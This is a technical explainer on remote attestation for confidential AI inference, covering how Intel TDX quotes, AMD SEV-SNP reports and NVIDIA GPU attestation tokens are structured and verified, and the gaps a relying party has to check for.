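# Remote attestation for AI inference: what a hardware quote proves and how it is verified

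## What are trusted execution environments, and why run AI inference in them?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a computer whose code and data the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. Most phones have one, which guards data such as the face template that unlocks the screen (Allen, Anchuri et al., *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026). Intel and AMD have since built TEEs into server processors, and cloud companies sell them under the name confidential computing. TEEs support remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement, called a quote, about the software the TEE loaded, and a program on another machine checks the quote before sending anything secret. Some AI companies now run inference (producing a model's answer to a prompt) inside TEEs and offer customers quotes as evidence of what software was loaded.

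### The gap that ordinary encryption leaves

Encryption protects a prompt on the disk and on the network, but not while a model is processing it, because the processor must do arithmetic on the unencrypted values of the prompt and the model's weights (its learned parameters). This is the starting premise of Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design paper *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). During processing, the prompt sits in memory as plaintext, where the host's operating system and anyone with privileged access to the machine can read it (Kerner, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, 2026).

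Customers usually get a promise instead. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises that the company does not keep eligible customers' prompts or answers after processing a request, except for images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which it keeps for manual review. Customers cannot check this, because an answer looks the same whether the provider deleted the prompt or kept it.

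Retention policies also change. Anthropic has imposed a 30-day retention period on business customers who want its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Kerner relays reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after a retention change. A provider that holds text also doesn't fully control where it goes. The New York Times' copyright suit compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats, according to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*.

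Cryptography offers ways to compute on data that no single party can read, but they are very slow. In multi-party computation, several machines process a prompt jointly without any one of them being able to read it. Allen and colleagues cite about five minutes per token (roughly a short word) for a leading system running a model with 7 billion parameters. They give an overhead below 7% for inference in a TEE with an NVIDIA graphics processor on an 8-billion-parameter model, and near zero on a 70-billion-parameter one. This difference in speed is the main reason to use TEEs. The comparison is not quite like for like, because multi-party computation requires the user to trust that the participating machines are not colluding, while a TEE requires trust in a chip manufacturer.

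### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Attestation needs only a little standard cryptography. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length; SHA-384, a common choice, produces 48 bytes. Changing one character of the input produces a very different output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output, so 48 bytes can identify a disk image of many gigabytes. In a TEE, a measurement is a hash of code or configuration, recorded by the hardware or by software that has already been measured.

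To make a digital signature, the holder of a private key computes a signature over a message. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that this private key signed exactly that message, but the check doesn't show whose key it was. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular holder. The key that signed the certificate has its own certificate, so the certificates form a chain. In attestation, the chain runs from the key that signed the quote up to the chip vendor's root certificate, which the checking program must already have from a source it trusts. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) notes that without the chain, all anyone knows is that some key signed the hash.

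### Confidential virtual machines and measured boot

A cloud server usually runs several customers' workloads at once. A program called the hypervisor divides the server into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. The hypervisor manages the virtual machines' memory, so it can normally read that memory too, and so can whoever controls the hypervisor.

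A confidential virtual machine prevents the hypervisor from reading the guest's data in memory. The processor encrypts that data before sending it to the memory chips, using a key that the hardware generates and holds in registers no software can access. The hypervisor still allocates memory and passes along disk and network traffic, but if it reads the guest's memory, it gets ciphertext at best. Gloria Z points out that information still leaks, because the hypervisor can observe which parts of memory the guest uses and when.

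Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protects a virtual machine, which Intel calls a trust domain. AMD's equivalent is SEV-SNP. Intel's older SGX protected a single process and required developers to write software specially for it, whereas a confidential virtual machine can run much the same software as any other server. The drawback is a larger trusted computing base (TCB), meaning all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the guarantee to hold, because it now includes the guest's whole operating system. Large models also need graphics processors, which are separate chips with their own memory. NVIDIA has offered a confidential computing mode for its H100 since June 2024.

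Memory encryption would shield malicious software just as well as honest software, so the customer also needs to know what started inside. For a confidential virtual machine the hardware measures the initial memory contents. After that the machine boots in stages: firmware loads a bootloader, the bootloader loads the operating system's kernel, and the kernel starts the applications. In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before handing over control, and folds the hash into a protected register by the rule

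R_new = H(R_old ‖ m)

where m is the hash of the next stage, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Software can add to the register in this way but cannot set it to a value of its choosing. Suppose somebody swaps in a bootloader that leaks secrets. The firmware folds in that bootloader's hash before the bootloader runs, and nothing the bootloader adds later can bring the register back to the value that an honest boot would have left there. Measured boot does not stop the leaky bootloader, though. It leaves a record, and somebody has to look at it.

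### From nonce to encrypted prompt

The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks the evidence, and the relying party acts on the result, for example by sending a prompt or refusing to. One program can be both verifier and relying party. In *Private Inference*, Phala's description of its own service, the customer's client software checks the quote locally. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, instead registers the expected measurements with Intel's Trust Authority, so that Intel verifies the evidence when a machine boots.

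A complete exchange, in which the client is both verifier and relying party, goes like this:

1. The client generates a nonce, a fresh random value, and sends it to the service.
2. Software inside the confidential virtual machine has already created a key pair in encrypted memory. It hashes the public key together with the nonce and puts the result into the report data, a 64-byte field of the quote that the software fills and the hardware does not interpret.
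3. The processor's attestation system signs a quote containing the measurements and the report data. The service returns the quote, the public key and the certificates.
4. The client checks every signature up to the vendor's root certificate. It also consults the collateral, which is vendor-signed data such as revocation lists and lists of current firmware versions.
5. The client hashes the public key and its own nonce, compares the result with the report data, and then compares the measurements with the values it is willing to accept.
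6. If everything matches, the client encrypts the prompt so that only the holder of the private key can open it. The host passes the ciphertext along. Software inside the TEE decrypts the prompt, runs the model, and encrypts the answer for the client.

Without the nonce, the host could reply with an old quote, such as one from a software version whose private key has since leaked. If the report data did not include the public key's hash, the host could forward a genuine quote with its own public key and read every prompt.

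Not every service that uses a TEE works this way. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an alternative in which the service provider decrypts the prompt at its own front end and passes the plaintext into the TEE. Such a system may still protect the model's weights, because the model's owner can run a similar exchange in which a key server releases the key to the weights only if the TEE's quote passes verification. But the provider can read the user's prompts. A customer who is told that a service runs in a TEE therefore also needs to know where the encrypted channel ends to judge whether their prompts are hidden from the provider.

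### What the chip vendors claim to defend against

In their threat model, Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that an attacker completely controls everything outside the TEE, including the machine that hosts it, every other machine in the system, and the network and storage around them. The attacker could be an intruder with administrator rights or the company that runs the service. Their goal comes from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, which wants access to a TEE's contents to be "not an economically or logically viable attack", though not necessarily impossible.

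Vendors claim that TEEs protect against software attacks. A TEE defends a process against an attacker who controls the kernel, or a virtual machine against its hypervisor. Allen and colleagues stress that TEEs were not designed to resist someone who attaches equipment to the memory bus, the wiring between the processor and the memory chips. The original SGX combined encryption with a tree of memory integrity checks. Server designs, including TDX and SEV-SNP, deliberately gave up the tree for a deterministic encryption scheme that scales to terabytes, in which the same plaintext at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Intel's documentation acknowledges this trade-off for the server version of SGX, and researchers have since exploited the deterministic encryption with devices on the memory bus.

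The hardware therefore needs physical protection, which the operator normally provides. This makes the same company an adversary in software but a trusted party for physical security. Vendors' marketing tends to blur this distinction. Manoj Govindassamy, Cohere's director of serving inference, told Kerner that nobody, "including Cohere, the cloud provider or the cluster operator", can see customer data. Under the threat model that Allen and colleagues describe, the claim holds against operators who attack through software, but otherwise depends on nobody tampering with the hardware.

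The limit applies to model weights as well as prompts. A RAND report on protecting model weights, as summarised by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, requires physical protection in the TEE at its two highest security levels, which are meant for models with dangerous capabilities. Today's server TEEs do not provide that protection by themselves.

Users must also trust the chip vendor. The protocol would not prevent a manufacturer, alone or with a spy agency, from issuing valid attestations for a fake TEE. Allen and colleagues add that a fake TEE could join a service undetected, though the ability to issue such attestations would not necessarily let anyone decrypt a TEE that is already running. TEEs do not guarantee availability, since a host can always switch the machine off.

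### Who offers it in late 2026

Apple, Google and Meta already use this pattern to run private inference for consumers. Outsiders can check some of these services more thoroughly than others. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on an open design for such services, finds Google's assurances hard to verify because the implementation is closed-source and Google provides no binary to inspect. It also criticizes the Anthropic paper for giving only a high-level overview. That description seems fair, although the Anthropic paper claims only to offer design principles, not a product.

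OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on November 25, 2026 that the company was testing Private Inference with a small group of customers. Faisal reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026) that the product is in alpha, that OpenAI describes its hardware as "attested confidential environments", and that it has given no date for general release. Before the test, OpenAI published a white paper on Private Safety Processing, a companion system that looks for misuse across related requests without giving OpenAI's staff access to the content.

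Cohere began selling an encrypted version of Model Vault, its single-tenant inference service, on September 16, 2026, at no extra charge. The encrypted version pairs a confidential virtual machine (on TDX or SEV-SNP) with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. Cohere says every inference returns an attestation report, and it plans to publish the full serving software so that auditors can look for logging or leaks. Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens on each request or only once, when the machine boots.

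Smaller providers such as Phala, NEAR AI, Venice and Tinfoil have made TEEs their selling point. Venice is a reseller, so its gateway can sit between the user and the protected machine. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains that Phala and others use TEEs to let customers check their zero-retention promise. The provider writes the policy into open-source code, and the attestation identifies the code that is running. The market is still tiny. Miller estimates that TEE providers together handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens a day that pass through OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to many inference companies. Phala and NEAR AI both reported security breaches in November 2026.

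### Three questions about any quote

A customer who asks one of these services for evidence gets back a few kilobytes of data. Structural verification checks whether the evidence is well formed by parsing the quote and comparing its fields with expected values. It doesn't check who signed the quote, so anyone who knows the format can write a file that passes.

Full chain verification checks whether genuine hardware signed the quote by following the signatures to the vendor's root certificate and using current revocation and firmware data. It doesn't establish whether what the quote describes is acceptable, since genuine hardware will sign an accurate quote for a program that copies every prompt to an advertiser. Appraisal compares the verified measurements with values the relying party is willing to accept, but it catches such a program only if somebody has worked out what code those values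 stand for.

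## What does an Intel TDX quote contain?

An Intel TDX quote in the version 4 format begins with a 48-byte header and a 584-byte body, followed by a signature and the certificates for checking it. The signature covers all 632 bytes of the header and body, but the values in them come from different parties. Intel's software and hardware compute some, the host chooses others, and software inside the trust domain writes the rest. TDX is designed to protect the trust domain from the host, so a relying party needs to know which fields the host controls.

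### From report to quote

To get a quote, a program inside the trust domain first chooses 64 bytes of report data and asks the TDX module for a report. The TDX module is Intel-signed software that runs in a protected mode of the processor. The hypervisor must use it to create or run a trust domain, and the module keeps each trust domain's measurements where the hypervisor cannot alter them.

The module gathers those measurements. A processor instruction then adds the module's own measurement and completes the report with a message authentication code (MAC), a short checksum computed with a secret key. Checking the MAC requires the same key, which only the processor can access, so only the same machine can check the report.

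According to a draft interface specification from Intel (2026), the standard report is 1,024 bytes long and has three parts. The first holds the report data and the SHA-384 hashes of the other two, which describe the TDX module and the trust domain. The MAC directly covers only the first part, so software that checks a report must recompute both hashes as well as check the MAC. If it checked only the MAC, someone could replace the measurements without being detected.

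A remote customer cannot check the MAC, so the report must be converted into a quote. The quoting enclave, a program on the same machine that is protected by SGX rather than TDX, does this. In the manual for its attestation libraries, Intel (2023) explains that SGX enclaves cannot run inside a trust domain, so the report has to leave the trust domain and pass through the host. The host can drop the report, but if it changes the report, the MAC check fails.

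The quoting enclave calls a processor instruction that checks the MAC without revealing the MAC key. If the check passes, the enclave signs the report's contents with its attestation key, a private key it generated when it first started. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) describes this step as replacing the MAC with a digital signature, which lets anyone check where the quote came from. Another Intel enclave has already signed the attestation key, which links it to Intel's certificates.

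Intel's documents differ on this key's type. The library manual describes a 256-bit key and lists the 384-bit type as not yet supported, while the TDX module specification from Intel (2025) describes a 384-bit key. A verifier should read the key type from the quote's header rather than assume either.

Quote generation can also fail without any tampering. The MAC key differs between machines and changes when the operator updates the processor's microcode or the TDX module, so a report made before an update or a migration will fail the quoting enclave's check. Intel recommends requesting a new report, three to five times if necessary.

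Some platforms have a built-in security engine and don't need SGX to produce a quote. On those platforms, a special trust domain checks the report and signs the quote with a key that the security engine certifies.

### Who fills in each field

The table below lists the fields of a version 4 quote with their sizes. "Host" means the hypervisor, and whoever controls it.

| Field | Bytes | Who sets it | When |
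|---|---|---|---|
| Header | 48 | Quoting enclave | At signing |
| TEE_TCB_SVN (version numbers) | 16 | Processor and TDX module | Fixed when the host creates the trust domain |
| MRSEAM (hash of the TDX module) | 48 | Processor | Fixed when the host creates the trust domain |
| MRSIGNERSEAM, SEAMATTRIBUTES | 56 | All zeros for Intel's module | Not applicable |
| TDATTRIBUTES (includes the debug bit) | 8 | Host | At initialization |
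| XFAM (permitted processor features) | 8 | Host | At initialization |
| MRTD (initial contents) | 48 | TDX module, from pages the host supplies | During the build, before the guest runs |
| MRCONFIGID, MROWNER, MROWNERCONFIG | 144 | Host | At initialization |
| RTMR0 to RTMR3 | 192 | Guest software | Any time after the guest starts |
| REPORTDATA | 64 | Guest software | At each request |

The header gives the format version, the key type, a code that marks the quote as TDX, and the vendor of the quoting enclave. The vendor matters because operators of an attestation system may supply their own quoting enclave, in which case trust does not come from Intel. With Intel's libraries, the header also carries a 16-byte platform identifier that stays the same in every quote from that quoting enclave on that machine. A verifier can use it to tell that two quotes came from the same machine, but not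 where the machine is or who has physical access to it.

**TDX module identity and version numbers.** MRSEAM is the hash of the TDX module. The quote also contains security version numbers, which go up only when an update matters for security, so two builds with different features can share one. To tell whether the module is out of date, the verifier also needs Intel's current list.

Both fields describe the module that was running when the host created the trust domain. The host can later replace the module without shutting down the trust domain, and a version 4 quote would still show the old one. Version 5 quotes for TDX 1.5 add a field for the current version numbers. Intel assumes that these updates always install a more secure module.

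Each bit in the **TD attributes** field switches on an option for the trust domain. Bit 0 is the debug bit. If the host sets it to 1, the host can read the trust domain's private memory and processor state. The hardware still signs quotes for a trust domain in debug mode. MRTD doesn't depend on the attributes, so a trust domain in debug mode can have the same measurements as one in production.

Intel's verification library doesn't catch this by itself. It checks the signatures and version numbers, but Intel leaves the caller to check the attributes and measurements. A relying party that checks nothing beyond the library's "OK" result would send its secrets to a machine whose operator can read them.

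The meaning of the bits has also changed. The 2023 manual defines bits 0 to 7 as debug flags and says verifiers should not trust a guest that has any of them set. The 2026 draft keeps only bits 0 to 3 for debugging and uses bits 4 to 6 for profiling features, which may leak information about secrets through side channels such as timing. It lets verifiers decide whether to accept guests with those features enabled. A verifier that follows the 2023 rule will reject a guest that is being profiled, which is a safer mistake than accepting it, as a verifier that tests only bit 0 will do.

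**MRTD** is a SHA-384 hash that the TDX module computes while the host builds a trust domain by adding pages of memory. The host decides what to load, but it cannot choose the resulting hash. For each page, the module mixes the page's address into the running hash. The host can then call the module to mix in the page's contents too, 256 bytes at a time, so a full 4-kilobyte page takes 16 calls. A final call closes the hash, and after that the host can't add more pages this way.

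The initial pages contain the virtual firmware, the first code the guest runs. MRTD therefore identifies the firmware but normally not the operating system or anything else that starts later.

MRCONFIGID, MROWNER and MROWNERCONFIG label the guest's configuration and its owner. The host supplies the values and the TDX module copies them, so they are not measurements, despite their names. They are somewhat useful because the host cannot change them after initialization, but a value in MROWNER is not evidence that the named owner had anything to do with the machine.

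**Report data.** The signature shows that some software in this trust domain supplied these 64 bytes. It doesn't show which program supplied them or whether they represent what they are claimed to represent.

A quote has no field for the time, which is one reason for the nonce. A version 4 quote also has no field that identifies a particular trust domain, so if an operator starts two identical trust domains on the same machine, their quotes can differ only in the report data and the signature. The 2026 draft adds a unique 256-bit identifier to later versions of the underlying report.

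### Replaying the event log

The four runtime registers record what happens after the firmware starts. Each begins as 48 zero bytes, and guest software extends it using the measured boot hash rule.

The contents of each register are set by convention, and the quote doesn't show which convention was used. Published accounts differ. Cheng and colleagues put the firmware's configuration in RTMR0 and the kernel, its boot parameters and the initrd (a small temporary file system used during startup) in RTMR1. They use RTMR2 for applications and keep RTMR3 in reserve. *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025), a survey of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, places the boot parameters and the initrd in RTMR2 instead. Intel tells verifiers to ask the firmware vendor about RTMR0 and RTMR1, the operating system's vendor about RTMR2 and the workload's owner about RTMR3.

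Suppose the firmware follows the first convention and records two events in RTMR1: it loads a kernel, then sets the kernel's command line. Let m₁ be the SHA-384 hash of the kernel and m₂ that of the command line. The register goes through these values:

R₀ = 48 zero bytes

R₁ = SHA384(R₀ ‖ m₁)

R₂ = SHA384(R₁ ‖ m₂)

The quote contains only R₂. Nobody can work backwards from R₂ to the kernel and the command line, so the guest also keeps an event log, which here has two entries:

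| Entry | Register | Hash | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RTMR1 | m₁ | Kernel image |
| 2 | RTMR1 | m₂ | Kernel command line |

The verifier replays this log. It starts with 48 zero bytes, appends m₁ and hashes the resulting 96 bytes to get R₁. It appends m₂ to R₁, hashes again, and compares the result with RTMR1 in the quote. If the two match, the log contains the hashes that the guest recorded, in the order it recorded them.

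Suppose the real command line opened a remote login for the operator, who edits the log to hide it. If the operator replaces m₂ with m₂′, the hash of a harmless command line, the replay gives SHA384(R₁ ‖ m₂′), which does not match R₂. Deleting the second entry gives R₁, and swapping the entries gives SHA384(SHA384(R₀ ‖ m₂) ‖ m₁), which also do not match. A false log would pass the replay only if the operator could break SHA-384.

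The log needs no signature of its own and can pass through the host like any other file, because the verifier trusts it only if replaying it reproduces the register value that the hardware signed. A match confirms the hashes in the log but not the descriptions beside them. If the first entry is labeled as a well-known Linux kernel, the verifier still has to get that kernel's hash from another source and compare it with m₁.

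A worse problem arises if the verifier checks only the runtime registers. The TDX module extends a register with whatever value the guest supplies and cannot check whether that value describes anything that ran. An attacker could build a trust domain with their own firmware, which extends the registers with the hashes from a legitimate machine's log, in order, and then starts a different kernel. All four runtime registers would match their expected values and the log would replay correctly. Only MRTD would differ from its expected value. The registers are therefore evidence about the kernel only if MRTD matches firmware known to measure the kernel correctly.

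### What "measured at launch" leaves out

Even a correct MRTD may not cover all of the guest's memory. The TDX module always measures the address of each initial page, but it measures the contents only if the host separately requests it. Intel allows the host to skip this request for pages that the guest's code will wipe before use. If the firmware fails to wipe such a page, the guest may use unmeasured data written by the host. The host can also give the guest more memory after the build is complete, and MRTD does not include any of that memory.

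The measurements in a TDX quote can be out of date even when the quote itself is new. Suppose an attacker exploits a bug in a network service and takes over the guest three weeks after boot. If nothing extends a register, a quote from the next day will have the same measurements as one from the day of the boot. A fresh nonce shows only that the signature is new. Cheng and colleagues note that TDX detects changes the host makes to a guest's private memory but adds no protection against an attacker who diverts a program's execution from within. The guest owner is responsible for guarding against that kind of attack.

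A quote also doesn't cover files that the guest reads from disk unless a program measures them. The host controls the disk and can change those files at any time. This matters for AI because models and datasets are often very large. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure data that does not fit into protected memory. If a dataset does fit, the system hashes it once while loading it, and the hash stays correct because the host cannot alter the copy in protected memory. If it doesn't fit, the system measures each record when the program reads it. Training programs read records in random order, so the system uses a hash that gives the same result in any order. The final measurements go into the report data. The paper reports less than 11% overhead for common operations in an implementation on TDX with an NVIDIA H100.

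In that design, the guest's own software takes the measurements. The quote authenticates the values it recorded, but the verifier has to trust the software to have measured correctly.

The host can also attach a helper, which Intel calls a service TD, to a trust domain. The only current type handles migration from one machine to another. Intel's specification allows the host to attach a service TD without the trust domain's approval or knowledge. The report includes a hash of any attached service TDs. The version 5 quote for TDX 1.5 has a field for this hash, but the version 4 quote does not. With a version 4 quote, a verifier can still check bit 29 of the attributes, which in the 2026 draft marks a trust domain that the host may migrate.

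### AMD's report and Azure's extra layer

AMD's SEV-SNP reaches a signed statement in fewer steps. A dedicated security processor on the chip generates and signs the attestation report, so there is no separate local report and no quoting enclave. Eisoldt and colleagues list its main contents:

- version numbers for the hardware and firmware
- a measurement of the virtual machine's initial memory and configuration
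- 64 bytes of data from the guest
- an identifier for the chip or the cloud provider, depending on which key signed the report
- optionally, the digest of an identity key supplied at launch
- the privilege level of the software that asked for the report

The chip's identifier is paired with a key that AMD derives from secrets in that one chip. The key paired with the cloud provider's identifier belongs to the provider, so that customers' workloads can move among its machines.

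SEV-SNP has no counterpart to the four runtime registers. Its launch measurement corresponds to MRTD and, like MRTD, typically covers only the virtual firmware. Eisoldt and colleagues consider this insufficient, because the operating system and its files could be anything. One remedy is measured direct boot, in which the hypervisor writes the hashes of the kernel, initrd and command line into a table inside the firmware image before launch. The launch measurement includes this table, and the firmware checks each component against it during startup. If the host supplies the wrong hashes, the launch measurement changes. If it supplies the right hashes but a different kernel, the firmware's check fails. The launch measurement therefore covers the firmware and the kernel together, but it cannot record anything that happens later.

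The privilege level in the report matters because SEV-SNP can divide a guest into four levels, from VMPL0, the most privileged, to VMPL3. Software at VMPL0 can provide services to an operating system at a less privileged level and control which memory that system may use. Similarly, a TDX trust domain can contain up to three nested virtual machines.

Microsoft uses such a layer, which it calls a paravisor, in Azure's confidential virtual machines. The paravisor starts first, inside the TEE, and the customer's operating system runs with fewer privileges. The hardware's launch measurement covers the paravisor but not the customer's operating system, so a customer who compares it with a known value learns only which version of Microsoft's software started.

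The customer's boot measurements go into a virtual TPM instead, which is a software imitation of a security chip with registers much like the RTMRs. To learn what the customer's system loaded, a verifier has to check the hardware quote, which covers Microsoft's layer, and then a separate quote from the virtual TPM. Microsoft's layer provides that virtual TPM, so the evidence about the customer's system is only as good as Microsoft's software. Microsoft is also the host, which TDX is designed to treat as an adversary. Eisoldt and colleagues found that all the major cloud providers they studied keep control of critical parts of the software that customers have to trust, which the researchers say contradicts the providers' claims to offer confidential computing.

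## What does a GPU attestation report add?

A TDX quote describes the CPU and the software in a trust domain's private memory, but most of a large model's computation happens on a graphics processor (GPU). The server copies the weights to the GPU when the model loads, then sends it every prompt. The GPU computes the activations, the intermediate values between prompt and answer. A CPU quote alone doesn't show whether that GPU runs genuine firmware or whether the host can read its memory. A GPU attestation report adds signed evidence about the GPU's identity, firmware and configuration.

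NVIDIA has published few details of how its GPUs protect data. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs much of the design from traces of open-source driver code and traffic intercepted on an H100, compared with NVIDIA's patents. It notes that a GPU can compute only on plaintext, so code and data sit unencrypted in its memory while the model runs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes data in GPU memory as encrypted, which conflicts with this account. Protection in GPU memory comes from blocking access and from the difficulty of probing memory chips inside the GPU's package. NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the package.

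### Confidential computing mode

The operator switches the GPU into confidential mode, which takes effect at the next reset. During boot, the GPU accepts only firmware signed by NVIDIA. It sets aside most of its memory as a protected region, and a firewall blocks the host from that region and from most control registers.

Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading an H100's whole 16-megabyte register window, four bytes at a time. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned data. NVIDIA doesn't document what those registers do, so the researchers could not tell whether they matter.

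The GPU cannot read the trust domain's private memory either, so the two exchange data through a bounce buffer, a stretch of ordinary memory that both can access. The host can read this buffer too, so confidential data must be encrypted before it goes in. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that NVIDIA's driver inside the virtual machine and firmware on the GPU first agree on a secret through a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which works even when others can read the messages. They use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating hardware components.

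The two sides derive their encryption keys from this secret, which yields 44 keys on an H100. The sender encrypts each message with AES-GCM, a cipher mode that also detects alterations, and the receiver decrypts it in protected memory. Both sides count messages and feed the count into the encryption, so decryption fails if the host replays an old message.

The channel still leaks some information. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but leaves most of the surrounding metadata in plaintext. A host could observe the commands being sent, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop them. Transfer times also revealed the size of large transfers. They do not report reading any prompts or weights, but they couldn't assess the path that carries this data because NVIDIA's CUDA software, which programs use to run work on the GPU, is closed source.

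### From nonce to matching measurements

A verifier program, usually inside the confidential virtual machine, checks the GPU as follows:

1. It collects five certificates. Two come from the GPU: one for its attestation key and one for its identity key, which NVIDIA fuses into the chip during manufacturing. The driver supplies the other three, up to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier replaces that root with its own copy, so that a compromised driver cannot supply a false one.
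2. It checks the signatures along the chain and asks NVIDIA's server whether each certificate has been revoked, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP).
3. It generates a nonce, and the driver passes this to the GPU in an SPDM request for measurements. The GPU returns a report containing the nonce, 64 measurement records, and the versions of the driver and the VBIOS (firmware stored on the card).
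4. It checks the nonce, and checks the report's signature against the attestation certificate. The GPU derives the attestation key at boot from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware.
5. It uses the two version numbers to download two Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs), which are NVIDIA's signed lists of expected measurements. Each manifest has its own certificate chain, which the verifier also checks.
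6. It compares the measurements with the lists. One mismatch is enough to fail the GPU.

A GPU must be in a ready state before it will run CUDA programs. Software in the virtual machine can switch it to that state after it passes attestation. Gu and colleagues describe this switch as the user's choice, so the software in the virtual machine is responsible for rejecting a GPU that fails.

The "driver" measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, according to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* The user who started the thread had loaded a modified kernel driver and reported that the check still passed. The driver itself runs on the CPU, and NVIDIA's attestation does not check it directly. Yet the driver negotiates the keys for the encrypted channel, so a malicious one could give them to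 the host. Only the virtual machine's own measurements can rule out a malicious driver.

The report also contains no measurement of the model or of the programs that run on the GPU. If the check passes, the firmware and configuration match what NVIDIA published for those versions. The check can fail without tampering. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists a known issue in which it reports a mismatch at record 9, and says Google and NVIDIA are working on a fix.

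### NVIDIA's signed token

A client can send the evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) instead of verifying it itself. *Seamless Attestation of Intel® TDX and NVIDIA H100 TEEs*, by Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, says that NRAS fetches the manifests, checks revocation, compares the measurements and returns a signed Entity Attestation Token, a structured list of claims about the GPU. The relying party checks NVIDIA's signature on the token and trusts NVIDIA to have done the other checks.

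The top level of the token contains an overall result, the nonce, the issuer and a digest of each GPU's detailed claims. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* defines the detailed claims of version 3. The table below groups them by purpose and omits the prefix "x-nvidia-gpu-", which most of the names start with.

| Claim | Meaning |
|---|---|
| hwmodel, ueid, oemid | GPU model, unique device identifier, firmware manufacturer |
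| iss, eat_nonce | Issuer of the claims, nonce used |
| attestation-report-parsed, attestation-report-signature-verified | The verifier could read the report, and its signature is valid |
| attestation-report-nonce-match | The report contains the nonce sent to the GPU |
| attestation-report-cert-chain | Validity, expiry and revocation status of the device certificates |
| attestation-report-cert-chain-fwid-match | The firmware identifier in the certificate matches the report |
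| arch-check | The GPU belongs to an accepted generation |
| driver-rim-fetched, vbios-rim-fetched | The verifier obtained each manifest |
| driver- and vbios-rim-schema-validated, -rim-measurements-available | Each manifest has the right format and readable values |
| driver- and vbios-rim-cert-chain, -rim-signature-verified | Status of each manifest's certificates, validity of its signature |
| driver- and vbios-rim-version-match | Each manifest is for the version that the GPU reported |
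| vbios-index-no-conflict | The two manifests do not both set a value for the same record |
| measres | The measurements match the manifests |
| driver-version, vbios-version | Version numbers |
| secboot, dbgstat | Whether secure boot is on, whether debugging is on |
| x-nvidia-attestation-warning | Warning that NVIDIA has put a certificate on hold |
| switch-pdis (optional) | Connections from the GPU to the switch chips that link GPUs |

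NVIDIA defines the overall result only as success or failure, without listing which claims decide it. A careful relying party will therefore check the individual claims too, especially dbgstat.

Some claims have also changed meaning between versions. In version 2, "driver-rim-signature-verified" was true only if the manifest's signature, format, certificates, revocation status and version all passed their checks. In version 3 it covers only the signature, and other claims cover the rest. A policy written for version 2 that tests only this claim therefore checks much less when applied to a version 3 token.

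The definition of arch-check is out of date. It requires the GPU to be "either AMPERE or HOPPER", but a sample token in Intel's Trust Authority documentation (2026) shows two GPUs of the newer Blackwell generation passing the check. The device certificates in that sample expire in the year 9999, so NVIDIA would have to revoke a certificate to withdraw trust from such a GPU. A verifier that skips the OCSP check would not detect the revocation.

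### A report that names no virtual machine

The report identifies the GPU but not the CPU or virtual machine using it.

Suppose an operator has two servers. Server A runs a trust domain, but its GPU is not in confidential mode. Server B has a GPU in confidential mode. A customer sends a nonce, and the operator returns a quote from A and a GPU report from B. Both are genuine and contain the nonce. The customer's prompts then go to the GPU in server A, where the operator can read them.

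The software in the trust domain on server A should prevent this. The host decides which GPU to assign to a trust domain, so Chantasantitam and colleagues require the trust domain to obtain an attestation from the GPU itself. The operator's trick doesn't work if the software checks the GPU that its own driver communicates with and refuses to load the model when the check fails.

The customer can rely on that only if the quote shows that this software, including the driver, is what started. A customer who compares only MRTD, which normally stops at the virtual firmware, has no evidence that anything in the trust domain checks the GPU. The arrangement also fails if an attacker can forge the CPU quote. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* reports that researchers demonstrated this with a GPU report borrowed from another machine.

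### What composite attestation joins

Composite attestation combines the CPU and GPU results in one token. In Intel's version, client software in the trust domain collects a TDX quote and up to eight GPU reports. Intel Trust Authority supplies the nonce for the GPU request, verifies the quote and forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS. It then checks NVIDIA's token, embeds it in its own token and signs the result.

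This is convenient, but it doesn't prove that the GPU belongs to the machine that produced the quote. Intel's documentation says the client collects the two pieces of evidence independently, and that the GPU's server can be "local or remote". The relying party still depends on the measured client software to have queried the right GPU.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* suggests a closer tie between the GPU and CPU evidence, because it describes NRAS as verifying the GPU's report and the CPU's measurements in one bundle. However, the published GPU claims contain no information about a CPU.

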